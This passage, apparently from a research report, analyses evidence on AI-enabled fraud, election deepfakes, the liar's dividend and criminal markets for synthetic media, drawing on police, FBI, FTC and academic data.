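| March 2019 | A British energy company | $243,000 | The victim's insurer | A human mimic could have made the call |
| January 2020 | Disputed | $35 million | Emirati investigators | Accounts disagree about the victim and the place |
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Hong Kong finance companies | HK$200,000 | Hong Kong police, after nine arrests | How many of the loans depended on face-swapping |
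| January 2024 | Arup | HK$200 million | Hong Kong police | No arrests when the police described the method |
| May 2024 | A multinational trading company | Nearly HK$4 million | Hong Kong police | Investigation unfinished in June 2024 |
| October 2024 | Users of online dating in Asia | Over HK$360 million | Hong Kong police, after 27 arrests | How much of the money depended on deepfakes |

The two cases with arrests are probably the best evidence that fraudsters used AI, because the police did not have to rely on what victims remembered.

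These cases are a tiny part of Hong Kong's fraud. RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026) reports that police recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, 2.9% fewer than the year before, which implies about 44,500 in 2024. Three of the cases from January to November 2024 involved deepfakes. Their share of the money lost was much larger. The South China Morning Post reported that the Arup case and the May 2024 case accounted for HK$204 million, equal to an eighth of what Hong Kong lost to online fraud in the first five months of 2023.

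Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, among 11,565 technology crimes that cost victims HK$2.07 billion, according to the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). By then, cloning a voice took a few seconds of audio and a cheap subscription. Either criminals had little use for deepfakes, or victims and police had stopped recognising them.

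### The American figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the most detailed official source. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which in 2025 began tagging those that mention AI. Tagged complaints accounted for 22,364 of about a million complaints and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses.

| Kind of crime | All reported losses in 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
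| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of personal trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
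| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into making a payment, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. Despite the name, the FBI also includes phone calls and video meetings. A case like Arup's would fall into this category, but only 135 American complaints in it mentioned AI. Their losses totaled $30 million, only slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud.

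Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-tagged losses. The FBI describes fraudsters using generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives to promote fake investments, and using chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once. The figures don't separate losses involving deepfakes from those involving chatbots. The FBI also describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice. These applicants usually want access to a company's network, so the money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

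The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which collects consumer complaints, gives no figure for AI in its announcement for 2025. People reported losing about $16 billion to fraud, including $3.5 billion to impostor scams. These figures cannot be added to the FBI's because the same loss may appear in both. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies.

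### Why the AI share is uncertain

The FBI tags a complaint when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if that reference has nothing to do with a fake. In Hong Kong, fraudsters commonly persuade victims to invest in cryptocurrency and AI, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026). If an American lost money to a made-up AI company, the FBI could tag the complaint even if the fraudster had used only a telephone.

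The tag also misses victims who never realised that a voice or video was synthetic. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if most of these frauds had involved no AI, so it cannot demonstrate this.

Asking victims whether the voice sounded right doesn't reliably show whether the caller used a clone. Impostor calls worked long before cloning, and by 2020 some victims already believed, without proof, that a caller had cloned a relative's voice. Suppose, for illustration, that one impostor call in ten uses a clone, and that victims accept 83% of clones and 11% of other impostors, the rates at which Barrington's listeners accepted clones and similar-sounding strangers. Out of 1,000 calls, 83 of the 100 cloned ones would sound right to the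 victim, but so would 99 of the other 900. More than half of the victims who accepted the voice would have heard an impostor who didn't use a clone. Most impostors probably sound less like the relative than those strangers did, which would reduce the 99, but a frightened victim on a poor line may be easier to fool than Barrington's listeners.

Official categories also hide some cases. Hong Kong's police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but don't know how many involved AI. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* explains that the police treat AI as a tool, not as a separate kind of crime. Raza points out that statistics on business email compromise similarly include voice-clone fraud without counting it separately. But Raza also cites the FBI's reports to claim that synthetic-media fraud has caused "billions" in losses and that complaints have grown steeply over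 several years. The FBI's figures support neither claim, since the losses tagged as AI-related total less than $1 billion and the tag has existed for only one year.

### If a tenth or a half of impostor calls used cloning

Since nobody knows the share of impostor calls that use a cloned voice, the best one can do is to try out different values. Let c be that share, and let k be the average amount a cloned call brings in, divided by the average for an ordinary call. Then

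share of losses from cloned calls = ck / (1 − c + ck)

share of losses that cloning added = c(k − 1) / (1 − c + ck)

The second share is smaller because some victims would have paid an ordinary impostor anyway. The table applies both formulas to the FTC's $3.5 billion. The values of c and k and the fixed number of calls are assumptions.

| Assumed share of calls using cloning | Assumed value of k | Losses from cloned calls | Losses that cloning added |
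| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth | 1 | $350 million | None |
| A tenth | 2 | $640 million | $320 million |
| A half | 1 | $1.75 billion | None |
| A half | 2 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

If cloned calls work no better than ordinary ones, cloning adds nothing to the losses, however common it becomes, so the value of k matters as much as the number of clones. The listening tests don't measure k, because they tested whether people recognise a voice, not whether they comply with a caller's request. An experiment on compliance would need to randomly assign people to hear the same request in either the cloned voice of someone they know or a stranger's voice, and count how many agreed. A third group would need to hear an ordinary impostor's script, because a criminal without a clone would choose a story that suits an unfamiliar voice.

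The larger figures in the table are probably too high, because many impostor scams don't require a cloned voice. The FTC's category includes scams carried out by text message and email. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of texts about unpaid road tolls, according to a separate FTC notice (2026). People also lost nearly $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to those posing as officials. A victim who has never spoken to the real bank employee or official has no voice to compare, so the scammer doesn't need to clone one. The remaining $1.6 billion or so went to all other impostors, including fake romantic partners whom the victim had never met.

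Cloning should help most when the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI puts losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million in 2025, though its wording doesn't make clear whether this covers all reports of them or only those that mention AI. Even if victims reported only a tenth of their losses, the real total would be about $50 million.

### What happened to losses as the tools improved

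Changes in losses over time can also reveal an effect, even without knowing which calls used cloning. If cheap voice cloning had made it much easier to impersonate executives, losses to business email compromise should have risen sharply after 2022. They rose 13%, from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025, while losses to all internet crime doubled.

Extortion, which Bateman expected to continue mostly without deepfakes, shows a similar pattern. Americans reported losing $107 million to online extortion in 2019 and $122 million in 2025, which is a decrease after inflation. In Hong Kong, more than a hundred people received crudely altered sexual images in an email extortion campaign in late 2024, but the police knew of nobody who had lost money. Financial losses understate the harm, because offenders often demand more images instead of money. The FBI received more than 75,000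 submissions about sexual extortion in 2025.

Losses to impostor scams reported to the FTC grew by almost 20% in 2025, while losses to all fraud grew by about 25%. Impersonation therefore made up a slightly smaller share of the total than in 2024.

None of these comparisons rules out an effect. Banks and companies may have improved their checks at the same time, which would hide some of the damage from cloning. But a rise of 13% in three years is hard to reconcile with a large effect on payment fraud. The figures also fit Bateman's expectation that total losses would stay too small to affect a healthy economy. The $893 million in AI-tagged losses equals about 0.003% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime equals about 0.07%.

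### Growth figures and the $40 billion forecast

A Hong Kong legislator cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of 2024. The police replied that they knew of three cases in total. Both could be right if the study counted attempts that companies had blocked rather than successful fraud.

Deloitte, a consultancy, repeats a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023. It attributes the figure to "one report" but cites a newspaper article. It gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from one incident to eight or from 1,000 to 8,000.

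Deloitte forecasts that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year. Satish Lalchand, one of the forecasters, described it to Bank Automation News simply as fraud loss in the United States (Equipment Finance News, 2025). The starting figure is therefore not a measure of AI fraud, and the $40 billion also includes fraud unrelated to AI.

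Deloitte's staff made the forecast by scoring each of 26 kinds of fraud in the FBI's data for its exposure to generative AI. They then assumed a growth rate for each kind under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and their own judgment. The published forecast doesn't list the scores or the rates. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, gave $30 billion as the base case, which suggests that $40 billion comes from the aggressive one. Deloitte's conclusion that the cost could be "as much as" $40 billion is consistent with this. At the stated growth rate of 32% a year, $12.3 billion would grow to only about $37 billion in four years.

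Total losses have so far stayed close to that path. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But losses grew about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, before generative AI was widely used, so rapid growth alone is not evidence of AI's influence.

The forecast for business email compromise is a better test than the one for total losses, because impersonation is central to that crime. In the aggressive scenario, Deloitte expected losses from it to reach about $11.5 billion by 2027, almost four times their 2025 level. Total losses would need to grow by only about 38% a year to reach $40 billion, and they could do so through investment fraud that involves no synthetic media.

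## Counting the misuse: elections and public figures

The prediction about deepfakes that drew the most attention was that they would change election results. To do that, a fake has to reach and persuade thousands of voters, often within days, while a fake executive has to fool only one employee. By December 2026 people had made many fakes of politicians, and some had reached large audiences, but nobody had shown that any of them changed the result of a national election.

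### The 78 cases of 2024

WIRED magazine kept a database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged whether each of the database's 78 entries was meant to deceive. They also estimated how much the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

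They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Campaigns and their supporters accounted for 22 entries, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve their own material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. The 39 also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, which are not deepfakes, so the title is slightly inaccurate. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts to mislead voters.

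For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the price of hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor for the same job, and no estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. The estimates are the researchers' own. A few hundred dollars would still put off someone acting on a whim, but it is a trivial sum for a campaign or a government.

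Cheapfakes were also much more common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one during the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

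All these counts depend on what journalists and fact-checkers noticed, so any fake that fooled everybody would be missing. WIRED's list is probably incomplete even for the fakes that were noticed, because a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, which began a few months earlier, has 133 entries.

### The Slovak recording

The usual example of a deepfake that decided an election comes from Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary vote, a recording appeared on Telegram in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied having the conversation, and the news agency AFP called the recording a fake. But Slovakia bars the media from discussing campaign developments during a "silence period" before elections. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised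 to stop military aid to Ukraine.

Much of the suspicion comes from exit polls that put Šimečka ahead. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so they would have reflected any votes the recording changed. The gap between these polls and the result therefore points to polling error. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest the error arose because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters.

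The size of the audience is also a problem for the theory. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard the recording, while CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* puts the figure at more than 100,000. Fico's party finished about five percentage points, or roughly 148,000 votes, ahead of Šimečka's. To create that lead on its own, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from one party to the other. Many listeners probably supported Fico already, since the recording circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. But private forwarding may have spread it to listeners nobody could count, and a smaller shift could have mattered in the coalition talks.

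*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues the opposite, that the recording brought disenchanted voters to the polls. The paper describes its analysis as speculative because little data was available in early 2024.

De Nadal and Jančárik think the recording's audience was already receptive to it. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Prominent politicians also shared the fake, which gave it reach and authority that its maker may not have had.

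Nobody knows who made the best-known election deepfake. CEDMO reports that the police closed the case because they could not trace the culprit, and that a prosecutor then ordered them to reopen it. So the deepfake is no evidence about novices and doesn't help test Hwang's forecast that well-resourced groups would do the most damage.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is much better documented. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats there received a recorded message in what sounded like the president's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The FCC, the US communications regulator, fined the organiser. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a telemarketing company placed 9,581 calls. Other accounts put the number of recipients at 20,000 or more.

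Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, made the voice. He told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 (*A magician says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024). The $150 often given as the price was his fee, about what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect a human impersonator to charge. Carpenter had already imitated a senator's voice for the same client, Steve Kramer, a political consultant with some 20 years' experience. Kramer wrote the script, supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and had the calls appear to come from a local organiser of Biden's campaign.

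Nobody has measured how many people stayed home because of the call. Biden won the primary even though supporters had to write in his name. NBC News had exposed the fake the day before the vote.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call could have worked, because a voter would have had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. That condition seems too strict. American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, so a voter only had to believe that this recording was genuine.

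Kramer has refused to pay the penalties against him, including a $6 million FCC fine. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the only large payment came from the phone company that carried the calls, which settled with the FCC for $1 million. Less than three weeks after the call, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on recorded calls also covered AI voices.

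### Fakes that the victim could refute

Other well-known fakes of leaders failed quickly. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a crude deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and he rejected it the same day. Shortly before Ireland's presidential election of October 2025, a fake news report showed the favourite, Catherine Connolly, pulling out of the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

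Both fakes invented a public announcement, which the real person could contradict in public. Šimečka had the harder task of proving that a private conversation never happened. The fake of Mark Carney also invented a public announcement, but there was no vote for it to change.

### Are deepfakes more persuasive than text?

Unlike single cases, an experiment can show what difference a fake makes, at least to voters' opinions. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with technology companies and a professional actor to make deepfakes, which they tested in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans.

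Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some also saw an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a sketch by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

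If the six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two is a little over four percentage points. The experiment so rules out a large advantage for video but not a small one. The deepfake lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not by significantly more than the audio, the text or even the attack advertisement did.

All three numbers are high, even though video's is lower. About four in ten people believed in a scandal that never happened, and a headline was enough to convince them.

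In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. They did best on the most sensational clip, in which Donald Trump announces his resignation, with 89% identifying it correctly. Only 21% were right about a clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. A fake shocking enough to change many votes is also likely to arouse suspicion.

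The deepfakes dated from 2020, and nobody has shown that the result holds for the far better video of 2026. It might, since the text had no visual flaws to give it away and still deceived no more people than the video did. Later work is divided. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, also say that deepfakes may be no more persuasive than false text, but call the evidence scarce. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports an experiment that found harmful effects, which journalists' fact checks reduced.

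### The 2026 midterms

AI video became an ordinary campaign tool in the United States in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for advertisements that carried an AI label or that journalists or its own staff had identified as AI-generated.

| Count up to | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Average per advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
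| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | $610,000 |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | $490,000 |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | $620,000 |

The first two rows come from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and the third comes from *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle.

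Like the IWF's 260-fold rise, this multiple is so large mainly because it starts from a tiny figure, which was $50,000 according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The $187 million is also less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that campaigns and their allies spent on advertising.

The figure of around $600,000 is mostly the price of airtime and online placement, so it also doesn't measure what AI video costs to make. Campaigns could generate a clip for very little.

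Better tools probably don't explain the whole increase. PolitiFact describes a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared backlash from the press and public. An analyst told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since made the practice seem normal.

Most of these advertisements did not fit the old prediction of secret forgeries. One from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed the Tooth Fairy running out of money. In another, a fake version of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro told viewers that AI had made the advertisement. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had already found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

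The presence or absence of an AI disclaimer doesn't show whether an advertisement misleads people. In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer, but that includes any that used AI harmlessly. Advertisements showing the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments did not mention AI, and Georgia law did not require them to. An advertisement against Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim candidate for the Senate in Michigan, showed him playing a board game with a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", although it disclosed its use of AI both in writing and aloud.

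The most discussed example was an ad made with AI by the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, which showed the Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Bible in crayon. Dale Leal (2026) points out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that Talarico had made the quoted remarks, though in a different setting, and that a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds.

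Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI advertisements, and their party suffered heavy losses. This is evidence against a large effect, but the advertisements may have had a modest one, since Talarico might have won by more without them. The Warren experiment suggests that AI attack advertisements would work about as well as other attack advertisements.

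Undisclosed fakes also circulated. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) debunked a clip that could have frightened people away from voting. On election day, though, one of the rumours that strayed furthest from the facts did not rely on a fake. A ballot scanner in Westchester County, New York, broke down, and AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) describes how people claimed the fault was a Democratic plot.

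### Why cheaper fakes may have changed little

Kapoor and Narayanan explain such episodes by demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, so false stories succeed mainly with those who already agree with them. These people don't need a convincing video, and opponents are hard to persuade even with one. More fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, and AI doesn't make that attention easier to get. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) adds that a deepfake also has to be well timed to reach a scattered online audience.

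The argument fits the American record well. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to polarised countries with close elections, where both sides already reach all the voters they can. De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that it applies to places like Slovakia. Studies that find little consumption of false news often come from a limited range of countries and can't measure what circulates in encrypted chats. Even a small group of people who believe false news can have a large political influence.

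### Doubt about real recordings

A count of fakes also leaves out any harm from people rejecting something genuine. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried about this during the midterms. Chesney and Citron had predicted it in 2018, calling it the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, tested the prediction in several studies. Politicians who falsely claimed that a real scandal was fake gained public support, including from outside their own party. However, these claims were less believable when the evidence was a video rather than a written report.

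This affects how much of the liar's dividend can be attributed to AI. Politicians could dismiss newspaper stories as invented long before 2017. Deepfakes should make the biggest difference to denials of video, but Schiff and colleagues found that denying video was least effective. Their results predate the video models of 2025 and 2026, so viewers may now be more willing to believe such denials.

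Barari and colleagues found that people often reject genuine video without any prompting from a politician. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a real clip of Barack Obama apparently hinting at a deal with Russia's president after an election. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats differed more over the real videos than over the deepfakes.

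The experiment shows that doubt follows party loyalty, but not that deepfakes caused the doubt. Everyone in the second task knew that some clips were fake, and no group was unaware of the technology. An earlier experiment, which Hameleers and colleagues cite as evidence of distrust and confusion, comes closer to showing this. About 2,000 people watched versions of the fake Obama video that BuzzFeed had made with Jordan Peele, some without the ending that reveals that it is fake. These deceptive versions misled few viewers but left many unsure whether the video was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

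That effect was measured, but only on an attitude and after a single viewing. Researchers would have to show people the same authentic recordings every year, and record how many still believe them, to find out whether the effect has grown into the wider harm that Chesney and Citron feared.

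## What expertise was still needed, and who supplied it

A magician cloned Joe Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall, but the political consultant who hired him still had to write the script, choose which voters to target and arrange the calls.

Even when the tools are easy to use, misusing synthetic media successfully can require six kinds of skill: choosing and operating the tools, acting or impersonating someone, writing a believable script, knowing the target, reaching an audience, and collecting and hiding money. Few misuses require all six. A teenager who fakes a sexual image of a classmate already knows the target, can reach an audience through a group chat, and collects no money.

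People can stop needing a skill once someone builds it into a product. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Software with built-in translation let him write to people in at least 17 countries.

An offender can also hire someone who has the skill. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a buyer who wanted a sexual deepfake of someone they called their partner. The buyer sent a stranger a few photographs and reported receiving the video within a week.

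Finally, a fake may not need to be realistic to cause harm. The deepfake pornography site that Han and colleagues studied, which closed in May 2025, told visitors that its videos were fake, yet the videos had drawn more than 1.5 billion views by November 2023. Han and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that victims' trauma and damaged reputations do not depend on how realistic the fake is.

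### Hiring someone to make the fake

In early 2020 there was almost no criminal market for deepfakes outside pornography. For *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, Volkert and Ajder examined more than 200 dark-web and other hidden marketplaces, forums and channels, and found one notable seller. Most of the discussion there was about how members could make deepfakes themselves. Sellers of sexual deepfakes advertised more openly on message boards and messaging apps, perhaps because many did not consider it a crime.

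Volkert and Ajder thought fraudsters had little reason to buy, because the public tools' output was too poor and an advertisement might attract the police. They searched mainly in English and could not see private channels, so they may have missed some sellers. They also couldn't always tell a product from a hired specialist. Some websites appeared to make deepfakes automatically, but their owners may have been running open-source software by hand for each customer.

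Security companies soon reported more activity. Recorded Future (2021) found sellers beginning to offer customised deepfakes and tutorials for defeating security checks. Kaspersky (2023) found deepfake videos offered on the darknet for $300 to $20,000 per minute. These were asking prices, which don't show how many people paid or whether the sellers delivered.

The best evidence on prices comes from Han and colleagues, who collected the public posts on the pornography site's forum in late 2023 and found 830 requests for paid deepfakes. Only 58 posts gave a usable price, because most buyers and sellers negotiated in private. Prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 for a one-minute video to $1,500. The $1,500 figure was a moderator's estimate for a scene so complicated that it would need a special effects professional instead of AI.

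If every paid request had led to one sale at the average price, sales would have totaled about $73,000 over more than five years. The real total could be much higher, because over 90% of buyers posted only one public request and may have gone back to the same seller privately. Even so, hiring an expert cost many buyers less than a graphics processor would have.

About 228 people replied to requests, but 10 to 15 of them wrote a large share of the replies. One seller answered 531 requests, more than two fifths of all paid and unpaid requests on the forum. Many of these replies were form letters, so they show who was looking for work, not who got it. Sellers supplied the technique, but some buyers contributed their knowledge of the target. In a sample of 263 paid requests, 31 offered the maker private or specially collected pictures or footage.

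Forum members also trained new makers. Half of the discussions in the forum's sections on making sexual videos were about troubleshooting, much like the debugging that delayed Mehta's students. People who had joined in the previous 45 days asked 39% of the questions. Members answered 81% of all questions, typically within three and a half hours. Much of the know-how was evidently tacit, since beginners still needed help from experienced members even though they had detailed written guides.

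Sellers now also work on ordinary websites. *AI-Generated NSFW Services Are Entering Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, 2026) reports roughly 600 advertisements for AI-generated sexual content on a general freelance platform that bans it. About 75% of these sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in the platform's mainstream AI categories. The high share of new sellers could reflect rapid growth, or it could mean that the platform regularly removes sellers who break its rules, so that most of those left are new.

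### Scam compounds and the division of labour

Organised fraud divides the work much further. Fortune (2025) describes compounds where a developer constructs the buildings and leases space to separate scam companies. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists technology, criminal services, money, people and political protection among the things that help scam centres grow. A face-swapping program can replace very little of this.

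Koorimannil's job was to write messages while posing as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He had instructions to make each victim fall in love within four days. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or roughly 1,700 a day. He typically chatted with just over 100 people at a time, so most targets probably never got far into a conversation. A scammer who can contact this many people doesn't need to know much about any of them in advance.

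C4ADS (2026), a security research group that worked with AP, examined the software used in such compounds. The software translates messages, drafts replies, and tracks victims so that one worker can hand them to another. Its chatbot can play a role, which may let a worker with little education pose as, say, an engineer. The software also helps managers monitor the workers.

Software therefore does much of the script writing, which Hwang had expected people to keep doing, but a worker still runs the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports that Eric Huber, a fraud investigator at TD Bank, said in a talk that the tools help a worker choose the most effective reply but do not automate the scam. This is a second-hand account of one talk, but it fits what Koorimannil described. AP also reports that scammers who bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars.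 That total doesn't show how much the software added, because similar scams made money before it existed.

AI has automated only part of the acting that video-call scams require. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that live face-changing lets a man appear on a video call as a beautiful woman. The software changes the face, but a person still has to charm the victim. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) describes job advertisements seeking people to make around a hundred live video calls a day. The compounds would have little reason to hire these performers if software could hold the conversation alone.

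Scammers who work alone can hire performers too. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advertisement offering them voice recordings and videos for a monthly fee. ("Pig butchering" is a scam in which the criminal gains a victim's trust before taking their money.) One advertisement doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a scammer can work alone without having every skill.

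### Reaching people and collecting the money

People who made fakes still had to find an audience for them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026. Members used AI to fill websites and run fake accounts, but said that avoiding platform bans took a lot of manual work. In late 2023, one member discussed a scheme to earn money from an invented influencer and guessed that 4,995 of every 5,000 imitators would fail. The company behind the original influencer had a marketing budget and many fake followers, which the imitators lacked.

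Collecting money also remains a separate skill from making images. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that a deepfake service had disguised its sales as purchases of video game content. The service's operators still had to hide where the money came from, even though their customers needed no skill to make an image.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for AI at each stage of fraud. They collected posts and comments from nine sections of a darknet forum between February 2018 and January 2026, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions.

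| Subject of the section | Posts and comments | Number mentioning AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI hardly appears in the discussions of laundering. Posts there also got more replies than posts on any other subject, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the work. But these figures only cover what people wrote, and a launderer who uses a chatbot to draft an email has no reason to mention it. More than half of the period also came before the release of ChatGPT.

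The forum data also suggest that people specialise. Only 259 users took part in both the bank fraud and laundering sections, compared with about 892 expected if users had chosen sections at random. The paper reports that 72% of users stuck to one stage of fraud, but this is weaker evidence because most accounts were active for less than a day. Many of these users may have been curious visitors who asked one question and left.

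### Is high-quality misuse still expert work?

Security companies tend to say that little expertise was still needed. Trend Micro's *AI Generated Media Drives Real World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025) calls the barrier to entry "minimal", and a later report from the same company, Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, says it "has collapsed". The later report also describes criminal services that help customers get past banks' remote identity checks and provide tutorials and customer support, which suggests that customers still have something to learn. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, says some criminal AI services are little more than public models resold at inflated prices.

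Hughes and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI has mostly helped people who were already skilled. They also find that discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud is largely speculation based on news reports. Romance scammers were the main exception. In early 2025, one claimed to answer messages in a real-time cloned voice but to use live face-changing only in "very specific cases". This scammer had started with simpler deepfakes and used the earnings to buy a computer and software.

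The two sides partly describe different tasks. The security companies mostly describe how easy it is to get a tool, while Hughes and colleagues looked for people using AI to run a successful crime. The companies also sell protection, so they benefit from alarming findings, and people with a profitable method may not discuss it on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues think that the most professional groups commit most commercial fraud with deepfakes, and their data would miss those groups.

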